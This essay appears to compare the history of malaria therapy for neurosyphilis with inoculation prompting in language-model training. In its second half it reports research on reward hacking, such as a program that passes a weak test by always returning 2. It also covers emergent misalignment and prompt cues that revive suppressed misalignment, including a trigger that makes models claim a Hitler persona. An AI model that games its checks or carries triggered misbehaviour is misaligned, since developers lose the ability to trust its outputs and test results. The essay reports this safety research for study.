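After Ellery left in 1929, the results at Mont Park were much worse than his. A psychiatrist named Prendergast reported on 66 men with general paresis who were admitted between 1936 and 1938 and received both malaria and tryparsamide. He counted 13.5% as remissions, meaning they left the hospital and could do some kind of work, usually below their old level. Another 21% went home unable to work. Prendergast still believed in malaria therapy and thought the men had come for treatment too late. Clayton doubts this explanation because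 many of Ellery's patients had also been ill for a long time.

AI developers make a comparison like Ellery's when they credit a safety measure with the difference between a new model and an older one. The new model has usually also had different training data, other new measures and perhaps different tests. Part of Leike's evidence that simple interventions work well has this weakness, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from earlier models in much more than its training against blackmail. Developers can avoid the problem by training two copies of one model, one with the measure and one without.

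### The case that it helped

Clayton does not claim to have shown that malaria therapy was useless. She studied one doctor's patients at one hospital, and for later years she could not separate the therapy's effects from those of other changes. She would like someone to examine the records of Wagner-Jauregg's own clinic, if they survive.

Many writers still describe the treatment as a success. *Benefits and risks of psychiatric actions* calls it the first effective treatment in psychiatry. *Curing insanity with malaria*, a forum post, cites the Dutch survival figures as evidence that treated patients had significantly better chances of survival, but doesn't mention how doctors chose those patients or how long the patients waited for treatment.

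There are better arguments that the therapy worked. In Clayton's figures, even among the involuntary patients, 22% went home within about a year and a half, several times Ellery's 4%. At Callan Park, an asylum in Sydney, Clifford Henry compared 190 patients who had received malaria with 349 from earlier years. He found that 15% of the treated patients went home, compared with 6.6% of the earlier patients. About half of the treated patients who went home earned a living, while none of the earlier ones did. Two months after admission, 11% of the treated patients had died, compared with 21.5% of the earlier patients.

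Henry's comparison has most of the faults of Ellery's. He compared patients with any form of neurosyphilis to patients with general paresis, and patients who died in their first days at the asylum could not join the malaria group. The disease may also have been changing. Hare, a British psychiatrist, found that general paresis had started becoming rarer and milder before doctors had malaria therapy or penicillin. If he was right, later patients would have done better than earlier ones regardless of treatment.

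Long-term follow-up provides stronger evidence. Benjamin Reid, a psychiatric medical officer in Britain, thought his colleagues had judged malaria therapy too soon after treatment. In 1932 he reported that only 12% of the patients he followed up were alive and mentally well six to nine years after treatment. He wrote that this "must diminish a too optimistic outlook," but he still thought the treatment had value.

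That conclusion seems fair. General paresis usually killed untreated patients within four years, and complete remissions rarely lasted long. If most of Reid's patients had the disease, 12% in good mental health after six years or more is better than would be expected without treatment. However, most of them had also received tryparsamide, and Reid had no untreated group.

Together, the fevers, drugs and nursing probably helped a minority of patients, and nobody can now tell how much of that benefit came from the malaria. The benefit was probably too small to justify the treatment's reputation. A hospital director who read the published figures in the 1920s would have expected about half his patients to improve. He would have weighed that expectation against a risk of death as high as one in five, when the real benefit might have been much smaller.

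### Two earlier warnings

*The History of Malariotherapy for Neurosyphilis* (Austin, Stolley and Lasky, JAMA, 1992) drew a parallel with AIDS, a fatal disease whose patients were pressing for new drugs before controlled trials had tested them. The patients had a strong argument, since many would die before a trial finished. But early access can make a trial harder to run later. By 1931 Wagner-Jauregg felt that he could no longer withhold malaria from anyone, though he had never shown that it was better than no treatment.

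The first AIDS drug, AZT, shows how quickly a trial can reveal whether a treatment works when a disease kills fast. Researchers stopped a placebo-controlled trial in 1986, after 19 of 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of 145 on the drug. Doctors then hoped that AZT would also help infected people who had no symptoms yet. In Concorde, a much longer trial, starting the drug early did not help them live longer. Doctors who gave malaria to syphilis patients without symptoms never ran a trial of that kind.

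Fiolet and Daey Ouwens applied the history of malaria therapy to Covid-19 in November 2020, when the disease had killed more than a million people. They described the therapy as a Nobel Prize-winning treatment "of uncertain benefit" and argued that an urgent need can weaken critical judgement. They wanted doctors to balance speed against careful research and ethics.

Covid-19 had already produced an example of each. In March 2020 the FDA authorised emergency use of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on very little evidence. That month, British researchers began RECOVERY, a trial that randomly assigned thousands of hospital patients to one of several possible treatments or to usual care. By mid-June the trial had found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, and that dexamethasone, a steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%.

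## What followed from not knowing how malaria therapy worked

Malaria therapy probably helped a minority of patients with general paresis, but nobody knew which part of it helped them. Patients received an infection, several high fevers, quinine, an arsenic drug and weeks of careful nursing. If only the fever mattered, a hot bath might have worked as well without exposing them to malaria. Psychiatrists also had little basis for deciding who else might benefit, and many gave malaria to people who did not have syphilis.

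### Rival explanations

The simplest theory was that the fever killed the spirochaete. In that case, any method that kept patients equally hot for equally long should have worked as well as malaria, and malaria with only a mild fever should have failed. Other physicians thought malaria activated the patient's immune system, which then also attacked the syphilis. If they were right, an infection should have worked better than a hot bath that raised the patient's temperature just as much, and a high fever might not have been necessary.

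The benefit might instead have come from the drugs. Patients given only quinine, or only an arsenic compound, should then have recovered as often as those who also had malaria. Or it might have come from good food and attentive nurses, in which case patients on the same ward who had no fever should also have improved.

In *Pyretotherapy in neurosyphilis*, a medical student's thesis from Nebraska, Semrad (1934) collected about a dozen theories of how malaria therapy worked and declined to choose between them. Some contradicted each other. Otto Pötzl, Wagner-Jauregg's successor in Vienna, thought malaria sealed the barrier between the blood and the brain, keeping harmful substances out, while others thought it opened the barrier and let protective substances in. Both sides had supporting laboratory results. Ellery compared injecting foreign proteins to driving a tack into a carpet, which a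 hammer or the head of an axe can do equally well.

### How hot the patients became

According to Markota, Kalamar and colleagues (2023), in *Therapeutic hyperthermia for the treatment of infection*, the syphilis bacterium grows best at 32–36°C, slightly below human body temperature, and a temperature of 42°C inactivates it completely. It lacks a protein that helps many other bacteria repair heat damage.

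Sources disagree about how long heat must last to kill the syphilis bacterium. Fischer reports in *Diagnosis*, an article on malaria therapy, that it can survive in the laboratory for three hours at 40°C, two at 41°C and one at 42°C. RAPS's *Bloodletting and Malariatherapy* cites authors who thought that killing it took six hours at 41–42°C or more, which they considered too hot for patients to bear.

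In the Vienna hospital files from the 1950s and 1960s, the first fever of patients with neurosyphilis peaked at 39.6°C on average. By the fifth and sixth fevers the average was 40.3°C, and no patient's went above 41.1°C. If Fischer's times are right, a fever that stayed at 40°C for more than three hours could have killed many of the bacteria, but if the times in RAPS are right, almost none of these fevers could have. Wolff and colleagues recorded how high the fevers went but not how long patients stayed near the peak, so their figures cannot show whether the fevers lasted long enough to kill many of the bacteria.

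The clinical evidence was no clearer. Semrad cites reports that patients did best after a good number of high fevers, and that researchers had healed syphilitic sores in animals by heating them to 40°C. But he also cites successful malaria treatments in which doctors held the fever to about 39°C. Gerstmann, Wagner-Jauregg's assistant, was sure that fever was not the main cause of recovery.

In one experiment on the immune theory, researchers mixed syphilitic tissue with spinal fluid and white blood cells from patients, then put the tissue into rabbits. The rabbits got syphilis when the fluid and cells came from untreated patients, but not when they came from successfully treated patients. This suggests that patients who recovered had gained some defence against the bacterium. It does not show that malaria gave them that defence, because the researchers chose treated patients who had already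 recovered, and patients in spontaneous remission might have had the same defence.

Markota and colleagues think the immune system probably matters more than direct heat when a fever helps against an infection. They add that heating someone from outside also activates the immune system. A hot bath could therefore work partly through immunity, so even a good comparison between baths and malaria might not have shown whether heat or immunity was responsible.

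Malaria can weaken immunity as well. *Malarial pathocoenosis* (Faure, 2014), a review of how malaria interacts with other diseases, cites reports that syphilis progressed faster in people who also had long-lasting malaria, and that malaria could reactivate dormant syphilis. Doctors ended the induced malaria after a few weeks, which may have spared their patients this effect. If so, the length of the infection mattered, and the idea that malaria simply strengthened the patient was wrong.

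### Attempts to separate the parts

Wagner-Jauregg compared malaria with two preparations that were supposed to produce fever more safely, assigning patients to the treatments alternately. Malaria did better than both. With ten patients in each group, nobody given Saprovitan went into remission. Pyrifer, tested with eleven in each group, had some effect. According to the James Lind Library, he also found that neither preparation was especially safe.

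These results are weak evidence against the heat theory. A fair test would have needed larger groups, with fevers of the same height and length in both. Wagner-Jauregg did not need to match the fevers, because he wanted to know which treatment was better.

Results from heat cabinets suggested that heat alone could explain the cures. A patient lay in a heated box with only the head outside, and one common course was ten weekly sessions of five hours at 40–41°C. Fischer, citing a 1936 article by Norman Epstein, reports that such methods had cure rates similar to those of malaria therapy. Wagner-Jauregg replied that the immune response to the parasite added to the effect of the fever. If the cure rates came from different hospitals, this was also the kind of comparison he had warned against.

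Doctors also used the cabinets against gonorrhoea, with a clearer idea of what they were trying to do. The bacterium that causes it is sensitive to heat, so they could aim for a temperature and a time. In a study described by Markota and colleagues, patients spent about five hours at 41°C, usually over three or four sessions. Of 100 patients, 64 completed the course and 52 were cured. Another 24 refused to continue because they found it intolerable. Most patients could evidently bear a temperature that some authors considered unbearable. But above about 40.5°C patients risk heat stroke, which kills 20–40% of those who develop it.

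Ellery's trials of single drugs were even smaller than Wagner-Jauregg's comparisons. He gave four patients quinine alone, at the largest doses they could tolerate, and reported that their improvement lasted two to six months. Clayton quotes his description of one very noisy man who became an "industrious ward-worker and a rational talker" and later received malaria as well. Ellery concluded that quinine was a general tonic. Four patients went into remission on tryparsamide alone, including a bedridden man who had been having frequent seizures.

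Ellery had no untreated patients for comparison, so these eight cases show little about either drug. The larger body of evidence on tryparsamide cast more doubt on malaria therapy. Stokes, the American syphilis specialist, suggested that patients did about as well on tryparsamide alone as on tryparsamide and malaria together. If he was right, the malaria added risk and no benefit. However, Ellery had reported improvement in 70% of the patients with general paresis whom he treated with malaria and no tryparsamide at Sunbury, an earlier hospital, though there were only ten of them. Clayton found that he had overestimated the benefit there too.

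Nobody seems to have tested whether the nursing itself helped patients. Ellery's patients at Mont Park stayed in a new ward with conditions like those of a general hospital, while many earlier patients had lived and died in ordinary asylum wards. He could have tested the effect of the new ward by admitting some patients to it without infecting them.

Hospitals therefore had to guess at the dose. Ellery aimed for about twice as many fevers as patients in Vienna had in the 1950s and 1960s. Each extra fever put more strain on a sick patient, and nobody knew whether it helped.

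Physicians could have learned a great deal without a full theory of how malaria therapy worked. They could have assigned patients alternately to malaria or a heat cabinet, and to tryparsamide with or without malaria. Similarly, an AI developer who changes the training examples and the scoring at the same time can separate the effects by training further copies of the model with one of the changes left out.

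### From syphilis to other diagnoses

By 1924, some doctors were giving malaria to people who had a positive blood test for syphilis but no symptoms. Either the heat theory or the immune theory could justify this, since these people might have had the bacterium. But doctors could not use either theory to tell which of them would develop general paresis. Ellery wanted doctors to test the spinal fluid of everyone with early syphilis and treat any abnormality, apparently with malaria, before discharging the patient, even though mild abnormalities sometimes disappeared without treatment.

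Giving malaria to people without syphilis was harder to justify, because they had no spirochaetes for the heat or the immune system to destroy. By 1925 an Athens hospital was using it for several forms of psychosis, according to *Dromokaition Psychiatric Hospital of Athens*, a history of the hospital. Wolff and colleagues write that doctors also used it for depression, alcoholism and homosexuality.

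The best figures come from Vienna, where Heiss (2025), in *In the shadow of the “psychopharmacological revolution”*, studied the 1951–1969 records of the two adult wards at the university's psychiatric clinic. The university commissioned the study after media reports that the clinic had infected young patients in the 1960s purely for research. Heiss found 869 recorded cases of malaria therapy, which is probably an undercount because about a fifth of the clinic's files are missing.

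Of these cases, 772 fell into the five diagnostic groups he examined in detail: neurosyphilis, schizophrenia, intellectual disability, mood disorders and "psychopathic" disorders. In 609 of them (79%), the patient did not have neurosyphilis. The 97 cases outside these groups included alcoholism, neurotic illness and what the doctors called neglect or depravity. Wolff and colleagues counted 12 more patients with neurosyphilis than Heiss did, which hardly changes the proportions.

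Penicillin was making neurosyphilis rare. The clinic saw 65 neurosyphilis patients in 1951 and gave malaria to 35 of them. In 1959 it saw eight and gave malaria to four. Its use of malaria reached a low that year, but then rose to 35 to 45 cases a year in the 1960s, when new drugs for psychosis and depression were already available. The last recorded case was in December 1968. In West Germany, doctors had probably stopped using malaria for illnesses other than syphilis by the mid-1950s.

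The Viennese psychiatrists hoped that the fever would bring about an *Umstimmung*, a shift in the patient's state. In their theory, malaria put the body under stress, and as the patient adjusted, he or she would become calmer, come out of a stupor or, for some adolescents, mature faster. The close contact with doctors and nurses might also make the patient more open to psychotherapy.

This theory seems to exclude no psychiatric patient, since it covered both people who were too agitated and people who hardly moved. Yet only 13 of the 596 patients without neurosyphilis in the main groups were women, compared with almost a third of those with neurosyphilis. Heiss found no explanation for the difference, and the theory does not explain it. He also found that the medical literature said very little about why malaria should help patients without neurosyphilis. The one detailed account concerned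 children with intellectual disabilities. In a separate set of files from the clinic's children's ward, 22 of the 35 children who received malaria had an intellectual disability or early brain damage.

In 1960 the Zurich psychiatrist Manfred Bleuler described malaria therapy as "rarely effective" outside general paresis, though he still thought doctors could try it after other physical treatments had failed.

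### The patients called hosts

Because doctors passed the parasite from patient to patient, malaria therapy also needed a constant supply of infected people. By the 1950s there were too few patients with neurosyphilis to keep the chain going. The clinic instead maintained a strain in people without syphilis, so it could give their blood to other patients without infecting them with syphilis. The chain broke in 1959, and the clinic obtained new blood from institutes in Hamburg and Amsterdam.

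Heiss found that the city's large psychiatric hospital, the Steinhof, sent some patients to the clinic specifically for malaria and then took them back. Both institutions recorded them as *Stammträger* (carriers of the strain), which he translates as "hosts". The steady number of cases in the 1960s also suggests that doctors chose some patients partly to keep the parasite available.

He could not establish whether the clinic infected anyone only to use them as a host. Other patients with the same diagnoses received malaria without being described as hosts, so the doctors may have believed that the hosts would benefit too. He could not tell because their theory could justify treating almost anyone. If the clinic had limited malaria to a diagnosis for which it had good evidence, a host without that diagnosis would have stood out in the records.

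### Insulin comas, lobotomy and electric shocks

Before malaria therapy, psychiatrists could do little for their most seriously ill patients. Heiss argues that the therapy's success and Wagner-Jauregg's Nobel Prize made them more willing to try painful, frightening and dangerous treatments. In the early 1920s the Swiss psychiatrist Jakob Klaesi used barbiturates to keep patients asleep for long periods.

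Manfred Sakel developed insulin coma therapy at the Vienna clinic in the mid-1930s. Doctors injected patients with enough insulin to put them into a coma, then revived them with sugar. In Vienna they did this every day except Sunday, at least 50 times. They believed the comas starved the diseased nerve cells behind schizophrenia before those cells could recover. Hans Hoff, who directed the clinic from 1950 to 1969, had helped develop both this treatment and malaria therapy. He nominated Sakel for a Nobel Prize, without success.

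In 1957 three British psychiatrists, Ackner, Harris and Oldham, published a controlled trial in *The Lancet*. They gave some patients insulin comas and made others unconscious with a barbiturate. The two groups did about equally well, so the insulin could not have been responsible for any benefit. The trial tested the part of the treatment that was supposed to matter, although it did not explain schizophrenia or show what had helped the patients who improved. Physicians had never properly tested malaria in this way. Vienna continued to use insulin comas until about 1970, though less and less often.

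Lobotomy, in which surgeons cut connections in the frontal lobes of the brain, began in Portugal in 1935. By 1963 a treatment plan for schizophrenia at the Vienna clinic included it alongside malaria, insulin and the new drugs. In 1937 Mont Park became the first Australian hospital to use insulin comas, and in 1954 it opened a surgical unit for lobotomies. John Catarinich, who had been its superintendent when Ellery introduced malaria therapy, was cautious about lobotomy. He wrote that most medical advances begin with "an initial chorus of rejoicing" and later need "a good deal of modification".

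Karamanou, Liappas and colleagues write in *Julius Wagner-Jauregg (1857–1940)* (2013) that Wagner-Jauregg's work led to insulin and electric shock treatment. That probably overstates his influence. Asylums were full of patients whom nobody could help, and psychiatrists might have tried drastic measures without his example. The link is most convincing for insulin comas, since Sakel worked in Vienna and Hoff had a part in both malaria therapy and insulin treatment.

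The willingness to try unexplained treatments produced a useful one, electric shock treatment, as well as insulin comas and lobotomies. Ugo Cerletti introduced it in Rome in 1938. Psychiatrists still use it, now under anaesthetic, because it works well for severe depression, though they do not agree on how. Controlled trials, more than theories, eventually showed which of these treatments worked.

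### Malaria as a treatment for HIV

In the 1990s the American surgeon Henry Heimlich, best known for the Heimlich maneuver for choking, supported small trials in China in which doctors gave malaria to people with HIV. He hoped the infection would stimulate their immune systems. The researchers reported that some patients afterwards had more CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. This looked like an improvement, but the trials had no adequate comparison group.

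Activating the immune system is a doubtful strategy against HIV, which lives in immune cells. Faure cites evidence that malaria makes HIV multiply faster, in the laboratory and in patients, and that people with both infections are more likely to suffer liver failure, kidney failure and difficulty breathing. So a treatment that might have worked against a bacterium by activating the immune system could make HIV worse.

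The use of malaria to treat AIDS is the clearest example of how knowing the mechanism could have limited the therapy's use. General paresis and AIDS were both fatal infections that existing drugs could not cure, but doctors could not tell from those similarities whether malaria would help. They needed to know what malaria did to the immune system and what HIV did with activated immune cells. AI developers take a similar risk if they assume that a training method that reduces one kind of bad behaviour will also reduce another that merely looks similar.

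### Whether a theory would have changed much

One could argue that not knowing how malaria therapy worked did not delay the real cure. In 1943 John Mahoney of the US Public Health Service found that penicillin worked against syphilis, and by October doctors were trying it on patients with neurosyphilis. Penicillin had come from research on a mould that killed bacteria, so a better theory of fever would almost certainly not have produced it any sooner.

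This reply is right about the cure, but it leaves out the patients treated in the meantime and those given malaria afterwards. If physicians had known in the 1920s that heat was enough, they could have stopped infecting patients with malaria. If they had known that tryparsamide produced most of the benefit, they could have used it alone. Some patients who died of malaria might then have lived longer.

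A theory of how malaria therapy worked might also have helped doctors decide whether to keep using it once they had penicillin. Hoff and others insisted that the two together worked better than penicillin alone. One argument was that a high fever made the barrier between the blood and the brain more permeable to penicillin. Critics suspected that older psychiatrists simply did not want to give up a familiar treatment. A comparison of penicillin with and without malaria would have answered the question more directly. Doctors in Athens published a comparison in 1954, but they gave all 92 patients fever therapy and the older drugs, and added penicillin for only one group. In the penicillin group, 55% improved and nobody died, while in the other group 43.5% improved and 15% died. These results suggested that adding penicillin helped, but could not show whether patients who got penicillin still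 needed the fever.

It is less certain that a correct theory would have stopped doctors from giving malaria to people without syphilis. The Viennese doctors already believed that in neurosyphilis the fever killed or weakened the bacteria and strengthened the immune system. That belief gave them no reason to give malaria to a young man who had schizophrenia, so they adopted a second theory for him. Even when doctors know how a treatment works in one disease, it may work differently in another, and a doctor who wants to use it more widely can usually think of a way it might.

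The clinic could have tested malaria therapy for schizophrenia without a theory of how it worked. It had enough patients to give malaria to every second patient and compare the two groups, as Wagner-Jauregg had done with tuberculin in 1900.

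## Inoculation prompting, a safety measure used before it was explained

Inoculation prompting makes a model less likely to behave badly by asking it to behave badly during training. Two groups of researchers published the method in October 2025. A month later, Anthropic reported that it had started using it to train Claude, though researchers at the time could only partly explain why it worked. Researchers have since found a side effect that ordinary safety tests do not detect.

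### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming task that asks for a function to find the smallest prime divisor of any number. The automatic check tries only the number 10. A program that returns 2 for every number passes the check, and training then makes similar programs more likely.

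In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security holes the user had not asked for. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers produced it by training models on bad medical advice and on examples of reward hacking.

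Harmless training examples can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a copy trained on popular tastes did not. One interpretation is that fine-tuning changes the general character a model adopts, and that strange or careless answers in the training data are evidence of a bad character.

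A developer who leaves exploitable tasks in training may therefore get a model that misbehaves far more widely than the tasks would suggest. The developer could correct the scoring or delete the bad examples, but that can be expensive, and the examples may also teach something useful. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples and changes the instructions that come with them.

### Training on Spanish answers in capitals

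Tan and colleagues first demonstrated the method on a harmless problem. They took school mathematics questions and had a model rewrite the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals, even for questions that had nothing to do with mathematics. The researchers wanted it to learn the capitals without the Spanish, although they had no examples in English. They did the following:

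1. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left the questions and answers alone.
2. They fine-tuned the model in the usual way.
3. They removed the instruction and asked the model ordinary questions.

The model now answered in English and still often used capitals. When the researchers used an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish with normal capitalization.

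The separation was imperfect. GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals less well when the researchers inoculated it against Spanish. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, gave results that depended on the wording of the test. It wrote capitalised English in 35% of its answers under one neutral instruction, and in 75% when the researchers also asked it to be concise.

To use the method for safety, a developer replaces the Spanish with a behavior such as cheating on programming tests. The developer tells the model to cheat during training and drops the instruction afterwards. Physicians who gave patients malaria also caused harm on purpose, but they could end it with quinine, whereas a model keeps whatever it learned from training after the instruction is dropped.

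### The first results

Tan and colleagues tried a single instruction, which described the model as malicious, on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. It greatly reduced the misalignment in all three. The inoculated models did about as well on tests of knowledge and reasoning as models fine-tuned the same way without the instruction. They still wrote insecure code, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other subjects.

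Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on four kinds of flawed training data. The first was programs that cheated, and the second was restaurant reviews in which any mention of the ambiance went with a high rating. The third was mathematics conversations in which the user was always right, which teaches a model to agree with people, and the fourth was persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in every case and mostly preserved the skill the researchers wanted to teach.

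The most surprising result came from programming, where Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on programs that cheated. With two of the four inoculating instructions they tried, the model solved more problems properly than it had before training. They suggest that it learned from these programs to write correct Python and follow instructions, without learning to cheat.

Small changes in wording could spoil the effect. In the mathematics conversations, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked well, but telling it to "respond" as if the solution was correct worked much worse, a difference nobody had predicted.

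### Anthropic's use of the method

Both October papers covered only fine-tuning on fixed examples. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the method in reinforcement learning of the kind Anthropic uses to train its products. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in these tests.

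Anthropic also said that it had begun using inoculation prompting in training Claude. It had good evidence about outcomes to support this decision, because it could compare training runs with and without the measure. It measured the benefit with the inoculating instruction removed from the prompt, since users would not normally supply one.

### Three explanations

Most researchers who have studied the method think it reduces the pressure on the model to change. Training alters a model most when the model gave an example a low probability. If an instruction already makes the model answer in Spanish, the model gives Spanish answers a high probability, so training on them does little to make it speak Spanish in general. Wichers and colleagues give this explanation in a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog.

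In an appendix to their paper, they express the idea as a formula:

change in behaviour without the instruction = *k* × (level that training rewards − level that the instruction already produces)

The number *k* is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. As an invented example, suppose that training rewards a model for cheating on every task, and that the model never cheated before. If the instruction alone makes it cheat 80% of the time, training adds only 20 points. If *k* is one half, the trained model would then cheat on 10% of tasks without the instruction. With a weaker instruction that produced only 20% cheating, training would add 80 points, and the result would be 40%. The formula implies that the best inoculating instruction is the one that produces the most bad behaviour before training.

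A second explanation is that the instruction gives the model a more accurate view of its situation. Some training tasks have faulty scoring, and a well-behaved model might exploit them if its developer had said this was acceptable. A model that exploits them without being told this may learn that it is the sort of system that cheats. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommended telling models the truth about such tasks. If this explanation is right, an accurate description should protect the model, but a method that gives it no information should not.

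A third explanation is that training ties the behaviour to the prompt. The model learns to cheat when the instruction is present, and it seems to behave well afterwards because the instruction is gone. If so, any fixed sentence should give some protection, even one about astronomy. The sentence should also weaken the behaviour the developer wanted to teach, and the bad behaviour should return when a prompt resembles those used in training.

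These explanations overlap. In the formula, *k* falls below one when training makes part of the change depend on the instruction. A low *k* would weaken both good and bad behaviour, while the term in brackets can explain why inoculation suppresses one more than the other.

### Tests with irrelevant instructions

The meaning of the instruction matters, which it would not if the method worked only by tying behaviour to a prompt. Tan and colleagues took an instruction that had worked against insecure code and replaced the part about faulty code with a harmless remark, leaving most of the wording the same. This placebo gave no protection. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, unrelated instructions, such as one not to use a particular programming language, did much worse than instructions that asked for the bad behaviour.

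Wichers and colleagues also measured how much of the bad behaviour each instruction produced before training, and compared this with how well the instruction protected the model. In four cases the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This supports the idea of reduced pressure. In a fifth case, however, the instructions protected the model even though none of them had made it cheat before training. The researchers think this model was poor at following instructions.

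An instruction can also work because of something the model has recently learned. Tan and colleagues trained a model to speak German when told it was Alice and Spanish when told it was Bob. They then trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice". Afterwards it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When the model had not first been taught that Alice speaks German, the same instruction failed, and the model spoke German as Bob too.

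O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found something similar on a larger scale. They invented a new word for a "quarantine" mode and trained a model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave unsafely in that mode. Then they fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with an instruction placing it in quarantine. Outside quarantine, it gave risky advice in 21% of answers. A model fine-tuned with the same instruction but without the documents did so in 49%, about as often as one with no protection.

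One experiment by Tan and colleagues does not fit this explanation. A model trained on lists of numbers written by a model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. Instructing it to love owls prevented this, and so did instructing it to hate them, but instructing it to love birds did not. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to give more weight to the word "owl" rather than to prefer the animal.

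Later experiments also tested irrelevant fixed sentences, such as a fact about Venus, on seven sets of training data. In five of them, at least one irrelevant sentence clearly suppressed part of what the model would otherwise have learned. The proper inoculating instructions often weakened the desired behaviour as well as the bad one. So part of the benefit in some published results probably comes from changing the prompt between training and testing, and almost any prompt would produce that part.

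### Tests with adapters

Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later detach. They trained this adapter only on examples of the bad behaviour, then attached it to the model and froze it so that further training could not alter it. Next, they trained a second adapter on data that mixed good and bad behaviour. They then threw the first adapter away and kept the second.

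The researchers compared three versions of the frozen adapter across nine sets of training data:

- An adapter trained on the bad behaviour gave the best protection.
- An adapter of the same size with random weights gave almost none.
- An adapter trained on some irrelevant behaviour, such as writing in capitals, helped in several cases but much less than the proper one. It reduced the desired behaviour as well.

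Most of the effect therefore comes from the bad behaviour itself, as the idea of reduced pressure predicts. The smaller effect of the irrelevant adapter suggests that some behaviour becomes tied to whatever is present during training. The result counts against the idea that models need a more accurate view of their situation, because an adapter gives the model no information about its training.

That idea may still be right about reinforcement learning, which the adapter experiments did not cover. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and its understanding of the task may affect what it tries. MacDiarmid and colleagues compared five instructions in reinforcement learning and found that their meaning mattered a great deal. An experiment comparing true and false descriptions of the training that were equally likely to make the model cheat would help settle the question.

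### Costs that researchers knew at the start

During reinforcement learning, a model that has permission to cheat may try exploits more often, and training reinforces those that succeed. The developer accepts this in the hope that the model will not cheat once the permission is removed. But the model may still have become better at cheating, and inoculation prompting does not remove that skill.

Wichers and colleagues published several other limitations with their first results. A developer must know about the bad behaviour in advance to ask for it. In some experiments, longer training weakened the protection. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to behave badly when explicitly asked. They suggest a second measure to correct this side effect, adding examples in which the model refuses harmful requests.

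The most important limitation, which Tan and colleagues reported, is that certain instructions at test time brought back the misalignment that inoculation had suppressed. Instructions similar to the original one had this effect, which is easy to understand, but so did an instruction to write secure code, even though the training data contained insecure code. The researchers called this result surprising and had no explanation for it. They suggested that inoculated models might learn to show the behaviour only when something in the prompt triggers it.

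### Conditional misalignment

In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley, Tan and colleagues studied this problem, which they define as misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training context. They tested inoculation prompting and two more familiar remedies: mixing harmless examples into the training data and training on harmless examples afterwards.

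Most of the experiments used eight open-ended questions, including one about how to make money quickly. The researchers asked each question 100 times, and another model judged the answers. They then repeated the questions with cues from the training data. A model trained on code, for instance, might have to answer in a programming template even though the question was not about code.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts with cues |
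|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversation | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversation | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have concluded that all of these models were safe, or nearly so. The misalignment that came back was also broad, in that a cue about programming could bring out extreme opinions or harmful advice on other subjects.

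The fourth row of the table changes the interpretation of an earlier result. Betley's group found in 2025 that models did not become misaligned if the user asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 did become misaligned, but showed it mainly when a prompt mentioned teaching. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

To test inoculation prompting, the researchers fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that described the model as malicious. These copies then gave misaligned answers when several harmless instructions were used at test time, including some that asked for honesty. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on copies trained on secure code, so the inoculated training must have created the problem.

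The widest range of triggers appeared in an experiment with a hidden persona. The training data contained 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation mostly prevented this in nine of ten models, but when the researchers put the inoculating instruction back, those nine claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Instructions with the opposite meaning, or with only a few words in common with the original, also triggered the persona in some of them. One such instruction produced it in 90% of answers from some models and had no effect on others, although their training differed only in its random element.

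In this experiment, inoculation made the worst case worse, from 31% to nearly 100%, but improved the average case. If nothing but the original instruction brought out the persona, the inoculated models would do worse overall only if nearly a third of prompts contained that instruction. This is reassuring about ordinary users, who would hardly ever type it, but less so about someone trying to make the model misbehave, who needs to find only one prompt that works.

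### Why Anthropic's results may be better

Dubiński and colleagues give four reasons why inoculation might work better at Anthropic than in most of their own experiments.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, but most of their experiments used answers from elsewhere. To test whether this mattered, they trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. After training on another model's answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies to the eight questions 21.6% of the time when it was given the original instruction. The figure was 11.6% after training on its own answers, and related instructions then had no effect. However, training on its own answers did not reliably help Qwen3-32B.

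Anthropic's own work contains a similar contrast. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried rewriting finished attempts as though the model had been allowed to cheat, then fine-tuning on them. This left noticeable misalignment, especially in tasks where the model acts as an agent.

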